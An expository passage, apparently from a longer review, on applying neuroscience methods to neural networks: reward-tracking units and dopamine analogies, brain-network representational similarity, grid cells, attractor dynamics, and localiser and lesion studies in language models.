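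Separating reward from confidence requires a task in which the two differ. A researcher could tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point, then insert notices partway through a solution that change the points awarded. The table gives the predictions for a unit that tracks changes in expected reward, in confidence, or in progress through the solution. Both notices arrive when the chance of a right answer is 0.8.

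| Event | Change in expected reward | Change in confidence | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key step raises the chance of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| A routine step leaves the chance at 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A notice doubles the payment to 2 points | +0.8 | 0 | No |
| A notice cancels the payment | −0.8 | 0 | No |

In this experiment, a unit might respond to the words "doubled" and "cancelled" themselves, because they are good and bad news in ordinary language. Neutral symbols whose meaning the model has to learn would be safer. Announced points may also have little effect on a model whose training rewarded correct answers, so a unit that does not respond to the notices might still predict the reward from training. To test that, researchers could train copies of the same model with different rewards and check whether the unit's activity tracks each copy's own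 reward.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, comes close to such a design. The researchers trained several language models in a maze marked with neutral symbols, some bringing rewards and others punishments. They extracted the directions in the models' activity that corresponded to rewarded and punished paths. The punishment direction made words for failure and impossibility more likely and lined up with negative emotions. When the researchers added it to a model's activity during unrelated tasks, the model described itself more negatively.

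They interpret this as an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the model relative to its goals, and report that it exists before the reward training. It also differed between right and wrong answers that the model had given with similar confidence, so it doesn't just measure confidence. This evidence doesn't show that it is a temporal-difference error, however. When a reward arrives exactly as predicted, things are going well but the error is zero. A study that compares only rewarded with punished paths can't distinguish the estimate from the error.

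### What the dopamine comparison adds

Reinforcement-learning theory gives a reason to look for value in a language model without any reference to the brain. Developers often reward right answers while penalising the model for moving away from its original probabilities, with a constant, β, that sets the size of the penalty. If the training works perfectly, the result satisfies

β ln(π/π₀) = V(s′) − V(s)

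where s and s′ are the text before and after the next token, π is that token's probability after training, π₀ is its probability before training, and V counts the penalty as well as the reward. The right side is the temporal-difference error for a step without a reward. If β is 0.1 and training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, that token increases the value by about 0.07. A perfectly trained model therefore expresses these errors in its output probabilities, when compared with the original model's. Xu and colleagues cite a relation of this kind between probabilities and values as a motive for their search.

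The idea that a few specialised units carry the value or the error comes from neuroscience, and the theory doesn't predict it. Averaging activity over paragraphs also imitates neuroscientists, who average a cell's firing over time. Both were reasonable to try, but a network doesn't need separate cells that release dopamine, and the evidence for specialised units is the most vulnerable to problems with unstable selection and large activations.

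Xu and colleagues have become more careful about comparing language models with the brain. In February 2026 they described a reward subsystem "analogous to that of the human brain" and called its units vital for reasoning. In the current version, they call the intervention results "preliminary insights" and explain that the names refer to similar computational roles, that the units are coordinates selected by a probe rather than types of cell, and that the analogy does not establish a biological correspondence. This describes the evidence better, although the names still suggest such a correspondence. The names also depend on the disputed view that dopamine neurons signal temporal-difference error. If Coddington and colleagues are right that dopamine sets the rate of learning instead, a unit that tracks this error isn't like a dopamine neuron.

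Neuroscience's experiments are more useful here than its terminology. To adapt Schultz's procedure, a researcher could give a language model 20 rounds in which a neutral word precedes a reward, then omit the reward. A unit that signals prediction error should respond to the reward at first, later to the word, and drop below its usual level when the reward is omitted. A unit that signals good news would keep responding to every reward, and one that signals any kind of surprise would rise at the omission. If several units seemed to signal prediction error, the researcher could vary the size of the reward and check whether they all switch from a fall to a rise at the same reward size, or at different sizes like the optimistic and pessimistic cells in mice.

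## Whether brains and networks arrive at the same representations

Xu and colleagues searched language models for a variable that neuroscientists had already described in the brain. Other researchers compare brains and networks without choosing a variable first. They present the same images or sentences to both, record the activity, and measure how similar the two representations are. If networks regularly develop the brain's representations without being trained on brain data, it is reasonable to guess that a finding about one system also holds for the other.

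### Predicting neurons and comparing distances

The most common method is regression. A researcher takes the activity of one layer of the network for each image, z₁ to zₙ, and uses it to predict a neuron's response:

ŷ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

The researcher fits the weights on some of the images, with a penalty for large weights, and tests the predictions on the rest. A neuron's response varies between presentations of the same image, so even a perfect model would make errors. The researcher uses repeated presentations to estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling. If the predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.8, the corrected score is 0.5.

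The alternative is to compare similarity matrices, which are tables of how far apart a system places each pair of stimuli. Suppose a cat, a dog and a car produce this activity in two neurons and two artificial units:

| Stimulus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Dog | 7 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Car | 2 | 11 | 0 | 6 |

Neuron 2 responds strongly only to the car, and neither unit does. But the distance between cat and dog is 5 in both systems, √(5² + 0²) in the neurons and √(3² + 4²) in the units. Cat and car are 10 apart in both, and dog and car about 11.2. The two systems have the same geometry because the units' activity is a rotated and shifted copy of the neurons' activity. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, correlates the two tables of distances.

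Regression would find the match too, since neuron 1 equals 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 − 2.8. But with three adjustable numbers it could fit any three responses, so only new stimuli can test the fit. Regression also ignores units that don't help it predict the neurons. A network with these two units and 998 unrelated ones could still predict both neurons, although its distances might be very different from the brain's.

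Both methods depend on the choice of stimuli. If every animal in the set stands on grass and every vehicle on a grey road, a system that responds only to colour will group the pictures the same way as one that responds only to shape.

### The case for convergence

The modern case for convergence began with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014). They compared many networks and found that the better a network categorised objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level area for recognising objects. The networks had been trained to categorise pictures rather than to imitate neurons. Later work, summarised in *STSBench*, found that early layers best predict the first visual area, V1, and later layers best predict V4 and IT.

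In 2018, Martin Schrimpf, Jonas Kubilius and colleagues turned such comparisons into Brain-Score, a public ranking of models. It tests each model on many datasets so that a model can't succeed by fitting just one experiment. It has over 100 brain and behaviour benchmarks, according to 2025 slides from EPFL.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that such matches arise because networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better, although neither kind had learned from the other's data.

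Their measure uses pictures with captions. For each picture, it finds the ten other pictures that a vision model places nearest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. If two of those captions belong to pictures among the ten, the score is 0.2.

Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world in which every picture and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. There, certain learners end up with similarities equal, apart from a constant, to

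log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two events occur together with how often they would by chance. If each event has a probability of 0.1 and the pair has a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 5 and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. This value is the same whether the learner receives pictures or words, and brains would also converge on it if they faced the same problem. However, real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and the best match between vision and language models scored only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that score reflects strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

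### Similarity scores that grow with the network

Some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that bigger networks get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. One popular measure is centred kernel alignment:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of activity with a row for each of n stimuli and a column for each of d units, shifted so that every column averages zero. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If both tables contain independent random numbers, the score is about d/(n + d), when it should be near zero. That is 0.5 with 1,024 stimuli and 1,024 units, and 0.89 with eight times as many units.

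Depth adds to the problem because researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which picture goes with which caption and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold τ at the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with τ at 0.5 becomes 0.2.

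They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they present this as a refinement of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis rather than a refutation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the different results needn't reflect a difference between local and global structure.

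The remaining agreement is also coarser than "neighbours" suggests. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest make up about 1 percent of the whole, and a picture of a car may have no close match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the nearest-neighbour score for a vision model and a language model dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. In a set that large, a car's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for the vision model and captions about the same make for the language model. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement, so the larger set doesn't lower every score. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models remained stable, which suggests that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

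How a network is trained may affect its representations more than its size does. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proves that one family of networks learns the same representation, up to a rotation, from different kinds of data. These networks learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of another, and the proof requires both observations to show the same scene. A text model of this type with 109 million weights matched the representations of vision models more closely than any ordinary language model tested, the largest of which had 72 billion weights.

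The evidence is stronger for similar systems. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues related the representations of different language models by a simple rotation and scaling. That would help interpretability researchers reuse findings from one language model in another. The result is weak evidence about brains, since language models have similar designs and learn from much the same text.

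### Where vision models and the visual cortex diverge

Convergence among networks would matter more to neuroscience if better networks also became more like brains, but that trend has levelled off. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared over 600 vision models with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. The scores followed a curve of the form

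S = E − A(X + c)^(−α)

where X is the amount of training data, computing or weights, and the other letters are fitted constants. As X grows, the last term shrinks and S approaches a ceiling, E. Different architectures ended up at similar levels, although they differed greatly when training data were scarce. Behaviour follows another course. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found that larger scale kept making the models' behaviour more like that of primates after the neural match had stopped improving.

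Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, treats convergence as the default and wants neuroscientists to study the exceptions. One exception is that networks explain only about half of the variance in IT neurons' responses, roughly the same as ten years ago. Mineault also cites Linsley, Feng and Serre, who found that vision models with more than about 70 percent accuracy on a standard image test predict these neurons less well than less accurate ones do. Part of the gap may come from the recordings, though, because Gokce and colleagues found that fitting the regression with more brain data raised the scores more than anything else they varied.

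Muzellec and Kar found another exception when they reversed the usual regression and predicted a network's units from neurons. This was harder than predicting neurons from units, so the networks seem to contain dimensions that the recorded brain activity lacks. Some of these dimensions may encode fragile details of images, since networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images were easier to predict from the brain.

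Chen and Bonner, by contrast, found that brains and networks share a small set of dimensions. Mineault thinks both results can be true. If ten shared dimensions carried 90 percent of a network's variance and 990 dimensions unique to the network carried the rest, a measure weighted by variance would show a close match, but reverse prediction would fail for many units. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) supports a shared core. Among 162 vision models, those with more of the dimensions that recur across models better predicted both IT activity and people's judgements of similarity.

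A static comparison also misses how a response changes over time. In macaques, IT activity first reflects mainly what a moving object looks like and later represents its motion regardless of its appearance. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) found that no model reproduced this change, though networks trained to predict how a scene will develop came closest to IT overall.

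The match between layers and visual areas has a weakness too, because a network can predict brain activity well without being hierarchical. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans from V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area predicted the activity without developing a hierarchy, though the brain itself may still be hierarchical.

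### Sentence length, position and language

Brain scores for language models once looked even better than those for vision models. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best model predicted nearly all of the explainable variation in one set of brain scans. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which some researchers took as a sign that the transformer's design resembles the brain.

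Feghhi, Hadidi and Song (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, re-examined these data, focusing on scans of people reading short passages. The earlier analysis had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came just before or after a training sentence. Because brain activity changes slowly, the activity for the two sentences was similar. A simple feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did, and it accounted for most of the variation they had explained.

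Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring sentences together. The untrained models explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage explained. An untrained transformer receives the position of each token with its input, so even random weights can preserve that information. For trained models, length, position and fixed word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each word regardless of context) explained most of the match. Word senses and sentence structure explained a little more.

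The test compares how much each set of predictors explains alone with how much they explain together. Suppose length and position explain 20 percent of the variation in activity in a patch of brain, the language model explains 18 percent, and both together explain 21 percent. The model scores fairly well alone, but it adds only one percentage point to what length and position already explain.

Other studies are more favourable. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports correlations of up to 0.46 for models that read text in both directions and 0.65 for models that read from left to right. It also tested three similar networks trained on other data, to check that the match depends on exposure to human language. Several models still scored above average without position information, although a model can partly infer position from the words. These controls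 test whether exposure to language matters, but a model could pass them just by representing individual words. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews 25 studies and takes them as support for shared structure, but a review can't remove a confound that its studies share.

Training on brain data may produce a deeper match. In The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Mariya Toneva writes that language models tuned on brain recordings of people listening to speech can predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, using more than word length. This tuning makes the models better models of the auditory cortex. But because they were trained partly on brain data, the match isn't evidence that brains and language models converge on their own.

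### The grid-cell dispute

Grid cells show how much a match can depend on the researcher's choices. These neurons, in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex, fire whenever a rat is at any corner of an imaginary triangular grid covering the floor. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help the rat track its position from its own movements, a process called path integration. In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008), Burak and Fiete designed a network that could do this and had grid-like activity.

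In 2018, Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, and a DeepMind team led by Andrea Banino reported that networks trained to navigate had developed grid-like units. Nobody had designed the grids, so the result suggested that grids are a natural solution to path integration. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reproduced the grid-like units "under a proper setting of training parameters" and also found grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They took this as evidence that grids are an effective code, but it also means that a grid-like unit is poor evidence that a network is navigating.

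Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the claim in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained many networks with different settings. Most learned to path-integrate, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the form of the output the network was trained to produce. Networks that output plain coordinates had no grids. Other networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which fires around one location. These networks developed grids when each place cell had a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and only for some widths of that pattern.

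The shape of the target matters because it can favour waves of one particular length. To make a bump with a ring, a researcher subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one. If their widths are σ₁ and σ₂ and their volumes are equal, a wave with spatial frequency k has the strength

e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is greatest at k = √(2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²)/(σ₂² − σ₁²)). For widths of 10 and 20 centimetres, the strongest wave is about 65 centimetres long. Networks tend to learn strong patterns first, and three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular grid. Doubling both widths doubles the grid's spacing. For a plain bump, the strength is greatest at k = 0 instead. The researcher therefore largely sets the scale of the grid by choosing the target, whereas the scale of the rat's grid has to be explained.

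Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had helped develop this theory, replied in 2022 that grids appear when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the theory matched trained networks only roughly, and that the reply confirmed their point. The two sides disagree more about what the simulations mean than about their results. If the theory is right, path integration alone doesn't produce grids, and anyone using these networks to explain grid cells has to show that the brain's targets have the required shape.

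Later work replaced the disputed place-cell targets with other assumptions. Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues trained networks without those targets and obtained several groups of grid-like units with different spacings, as in rats. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) adds a rule that ties the size of a step in space to the size of the change in activity. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review, makes a narrower and better-supported claim about path integration than the one from 2018. Requiring an efficient code for position can produce triangular grids by itself, but their axes point in different directions, and adding path integration aligns them.

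Even a network with convincing grids may not use them to navigate. In 2023, Vemund Schøyen and colleagues removed different units from a trained network and found that the units with the best grids were not crucial for path integration, while others with band-like patterns were. According to the review, no one had reported finding the mechanism in Burak and Fiete's design, which depends on cells that respond to both position and direction, in any of the trained networks it discusses.

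### Fixed points and line attractors

Burak and Fiete's network stores a position because its activity can settle into many stable patterns, one for each location. Neuroscientists call such a set of patterns a continuous attractor. They look for similar structures in trained networks by examining how the networks' activity changes over time.

In a recurrent network, the next state depends on the current state, h, and the input, u, through a fixed function G. A fixed point is a state that doesn't change, so G(h, u) = h. David Sussillo and Omri Barak described a practical way to find such points in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). A computer holds the input constant, starts from states that occur during the task, and adjusts h by gradient descent to minimise

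q(h) = ½‖G(h, u) − h‖²

A fixed point has q = 0, and the state changes slowly where q is small but positive. The researcher then nudges the state in each direction and calculates whether the nudge grows, shrinks or persists. This can reduce the activity of hundreds of units to a few kinds of movement.

A line attractor is a line of fixed points. Changes to the network's state along the line persist, while changes in other directions die away. Suppose a network has two units whose average stays the same while the difference between them halves at each step. Then (3, 3) and (4, 4) are both fixed points. An input that adds 1 to each unit moves the state from (3, 3) to (4, 4), where it stays, so the network has stored the input. An input that adds 1 to the first unit and subtracts 1 from the second moves the state from (3, 3) to (4, 2). The state then moves to (3.5, 2.5) and eventually returns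 to (3, 3), so the network doesn't store that input.

Valerio Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used this idea in 2013 to explain recordings from monkeys. The monkeys watched moving coloured dots and had to report either the main direction or the main colour, depending on a cue. Information about both direction and colour reached the prefrontal cortex, so the irrelevant kind had not been blocked earlier. The researchers trained a recurrent network on the same task and found a line attractor for each cue. Relevant evidence moved the network's state along the line, while irrelevant evidence pushed it off the line, after which it returned to about where it had been. The network's activity resembled the monkeys', which made this a plausible account of how the prefrontal cortex ignores information it has received.

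Other mechanisms can solve the same problem. For example, a network could weaken the irrelevant input before it affects the running total. Marino Pagan and colleagues later found that individual rats trained on a similar task solved it differently, although they performed about equally well.

The same analysis works on networks that process language. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained recurrent networks to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The networks had approximate line attractors, with favourable words moving the state one way and unfavourable words the other. The researchers used a method from computational neuroscience to explain what the networks were doing, without having to assume that brains judge reviews in the same way.

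Another paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues from that year, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, compared thousands of networks on three tasks. The geometry of the networks' activity often depended on their architecture, so standard similarity measures separated the architectures. But the arrangement of fixed points and the routes between them often recurred across architectures. For instance, two networks might both have a line attractor but get a low similarity score because one attractor is straight and the other curved. In 2024 Laura Driscoll and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks reuse such structures across tasks.

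Kononov and colleagues compared training on rewards with training on correct answers and found that the training method can still change the dynamics. Transformers usually have no single function G to apply repeatedly, because each layer has its own weights and later tokens can draw on stored activity from earlier ones. A researcher would have to define a repeated step before looking for its fixed points.

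### From a matching representation to a mechanism

A good regression score is evidence that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can predict the neurons' responses to stimuli like those tested. Matching distance matrices are evidence that both systems treat the same stimuli as similar. Neither result shows how the systems produce or use the representation. Suppose two networks compute a running total of evidence. One stores the total on a line attractor, and the other stores every past input and adds them up again at each step. Their totals could match perfectly, but erasing the stored inputs would ruin only the second network's answers.

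Better-chosen stimuli can distinguish some models that ordinary stimuli can't. If two models predict the same responses to a set of photographs, those photographs can't show which model is closer to the brain. In Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses the remedy of finding cases where the models disagree and testing those. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a demanding version of this test. Researchers used leading models to create images that should precisely control the firing of a monkey's neurons. Models that had appeared to predict brain activity equally well differed in how well their images controlled the neurons.

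A model with the wrong mechanism can still be useful, for instance for choosing images for an experiment. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Mineault over whether such models also explain anything. The question matters more now that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on networks trained on brain data, expecting them to keep improving with scale. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should match both the brain's behaviour and its internal representations. This test would exclude models that do the task in an obviously different way, but both networks with a running total would still pass.

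A researcher can also remove the dimensions that an artificial network shares with the brain. If the network's behaviour stays the same, it did not need those dimensions, even though they predicted the activity of neurons. If the network loses one ability but keeps the others, it was using those dimensions, although the brain may use its own version differently.

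## Lesion and localiser methods tried on language models

Interpretability researchers have tried two methods from neuroscience on language models. The first, one of neuroscience's oldest, is to see which ability suffers when part of a system is removed or damaged. In 1861 the physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had been able to say little more than one syllable, and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Neurologists have learned about language from strokes and injuries ever since. The second method came later, when brain scanners allowed them to look for language areas in healthy people.

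### Localisers and double dissociations

A localiser is a contrast between two tasks that picks out the parts of a brain or network that respond more to one of them. To find the language areas, researchers scan a person reading sentences and then lists of made-up words. Both tasks involve looking at letters, so areas that respond more to the sentences probably deal with words, grammar or meaning. The exact location of these areas varies between people, so researchers run the localiser on each person before testing the areas it finds.

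A localiser shows where activity differs, but an area can be active during a task that doesn't depend on it. Lesioning the area tests whether the task depends on it. The table gives invented percentage scores for a two-part system.

| Damage | Language test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Part A removed | 40 | 88 |
| Part B removed | 87 | 45 |

Damage to part A lowers the language score and spares arithmetic, while damage to part B does the opposite. Neuropsychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation. The result for part B rules out the possibility that the language test is simply more fragile than the arithmetic test and would drop first after any serious damage. The pattern is good evidence that the two abilities depend on different things, but it doesn't prove that the system consists of separate modules. In 1993 David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced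 crossed deficits by damaging a small artificial network that had no separate modules.

### A "language network" in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the language localiser on 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded every unit at the output of every block, and calculated

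t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are a unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, s₁² and s₂² are the corresponding variances, and n₁ and n₂ are both 240. If a unit averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.4 for non-words, and both variances are 1, t is about 6.6. The 1 percent of units with the highest t became the model's "language network". In an 8-billion-weight Llama model with 131,072 units, that is about 1,311 units.

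The researchers then switched these units off in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", a Mistral model without them repeated the word "fool", but it finished the familiar sentence when as many random units were switched off instead. Switching off even 0.125 percent of the units lowered scores on three collections of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The selected units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences, as human language areas do.

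People with damage confined to the language areas can often still calculate, reason and work out what others are thinking. A language model, however, receives every task as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that without its language units it can't understand the input and so can't do any of these tasks. Their lesion experiments therefore show that the units matter, but not that they matter only for language.

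Two other localisers gave mixed results. One compared hard with easy arithmetic to find a counterpart of the multiple demand network, a set of brain areas that become more active when almost any task gets harder. The other targeted theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and wishes. It compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds involve false information, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind. Switching off the selected units had the expected effect on reasoning in three of ten models and on theory of mind in four.

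### Least-active units and outliers

Two members of the team soon helped to test these other localisers more strictly. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) covered 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion weights. In each, the researchers set the top 1 percent of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing 15 random selections of units and the 1 percent with the lowest activation.

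Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing units chosen with the arithmetic localiser did more damage than removing units chosen with the theory-of-mind localiser, which is nearly the opposite of a double dissociation. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stimuli and looking inside the blocks as well as at their outputs. They did not retest the language localiser, so their study does not challenge the original language result.

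A more general objection applies to that result. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activations are seldom zero, so setting a unit to zero can put a model in an unusual state. That state may lower performance even if the unit doesn't matter for the task. The risk seems greatest for outlier units, whose extreme activations may also explain the damage from removing "value neurons". Suppose a unit's activation is always close to 100 for sentences and close to 98 for non-words. The localiser will rank the unit highly because the difference of 2 is so consistent, but setting it to zero lowers its activation by about 100. Randomly chosen control units will seldom include one like this. Such large changes could also explain some of the harm from removing the "least active" units, if these include strongly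 negative ones.

Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits instead. They replaced the activity outside a candidate circuit with activity from a slightly altered prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet" instead of "The keys on the cabinet". If the model still behaves as before, the circuit is sufficient for the task. They did this in five models, for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, and five about its use, such as reasoning.

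The circuits for tasks about form overlapped little with those for tasks about use, as the brain comparison predicts. But the circuits for different tasks about form also overlapped little with each other, so there was no single language network. However, when the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, circuits for form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use. Two circuits can evidently do similar work with mostly different parts, so low overlap is weak evidence that two abilities are separate.

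### A double dissociation in larger models

The best evidence for specialised units so far comes from a study that dropped the localiser. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks on language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, for instance 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every unit in the MLP blocks, they calculated

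attribution = (z − z′) × g

where z and z′ are the unit's activations for the two versions, and g is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that unit. If z is 3, z′ is 1 and g is 0.2, the attribution is 0.4. A unit with a huge but constant activation scores zero, which deals with the outliers directly.

The researchers kept the top 0.1 percent of units for each task. Pairs of tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 percent of their combined units on average, and pairs from different domains shared 3.0 percent. With 1,000 units per task, that would be about 229 shared units for a same-domain pair and 58 for a different-domain pair. The researchers then disabled the units for one task and tested the model on the others.

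| Units disabled | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation. It includes the result missing from the earlier study, that a model can lose some of its grammar and still reason. The smaller, more selective lesions probably helped, because a model that makes agreement errors can still process a question, unlike one that repeats "fool".

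The main ablation is biased, though. Han and colleagues replaced each unit's activation with its value for the other version of the problem. A unit that tracks singular and plural will have nearly the same value for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so the replacement hardly changes it, and the model could still do arithmetic even if it needed that unit to stay active. They got similar results when they set units to zero or to their average, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

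Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary. Social problems mention feelings and physical problems mention materials, so the units might reflect topics instead of kinds of reasoning. GPT-2, an old model that can represent the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that shared vocabulary doesn't explain the separation, and controls for similarity of meaning supported the same conclusion. The "modules" are still loose, since two tasks from the same domain share fewer than half of their top units. The researchers also assigned many of the tasks to brain networks based on what is generally known about those networks, without scanning anyone doing the tasks.

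### Theory of mind with more stories

Twenty short stories may have been too few to find theory-of-mind units in a language model. For *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,400 new ones with the help of GPT-5, modelling them on material from brain-scanning experiments. In one pair, a player in a money game receives an insulting offer because of a glitch. The target question is what the player believes about the offer, and the control question is how much money the player ends up with. Using the same story for both questions removes many accidental differences in wording.

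The researchers made eight localisers from this material and tested them in 20 models by zeroing the selected units, which were at most 1 percent of the total. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units that responded least to the contrast. Averaged over all results, zeroing the selected units hurt performance more than zeroing the controls, for both theory of mind and pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words).

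In the statistical model, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, but only 0.06 of this was beyond the effect of the controls. About three quarters of the damage therefore came from switching off that many units of any kind. Only three of the eight localisers produced a clear or borderline difference from the controls. The localiser for what speakers intend to communicate, which should have been the best guide to pragmatics, was not one of them. Removing the units also impaired entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box. False-belief stories usually require this too, so the selected units may be used for following a story rather than for thinking about minds.

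The choice of method can determine which language appears to have its own units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports lesions aimed at Chinese or English in 17 models. The Chinese lesions hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but in 12 of them the English lesions did not detectably hurt English more than Chinese. Ranking the units differently reversed the asymmetry. A combined score for both lesions was positive in every model, but such a score can be positive when only one of the lesions is selective. In the invented table, part A's selectivity for language is 50 − 2 = 48 and part B's selectivity for arithmetic is 45 − 3 = 42, for a total of 90. If part B had no selectivity, the total would still be 48.

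Localisers and lesions can also be combined with the brain-prediction scores discussed earlier. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes lesions spread evenly over the layers, with random lesions for comparison. The damaged models became worse at predicting brain activity mainly in language areas. That makes general damage a less likely cause, but brain-prediction scores don't measure what the models can do.

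A localiser is an easy way to list candidate components, which then need separate tests. The double dissociation has been the more valuable method to borrow from neuroscience. It rules out the explanation that one test is more easily disrupted by damage than the other, and this reasoning applies to any system with parts that a researcher can disable.

### Giving damaged models an aphasia test

Aphasia is the loss of language after brain injury. The type of aphasia a patient has is more informative than a test score, since one patient may speak fluently without making sense while another struggles to produce single words. Several groups have looked for similar patterns in damaged language models.

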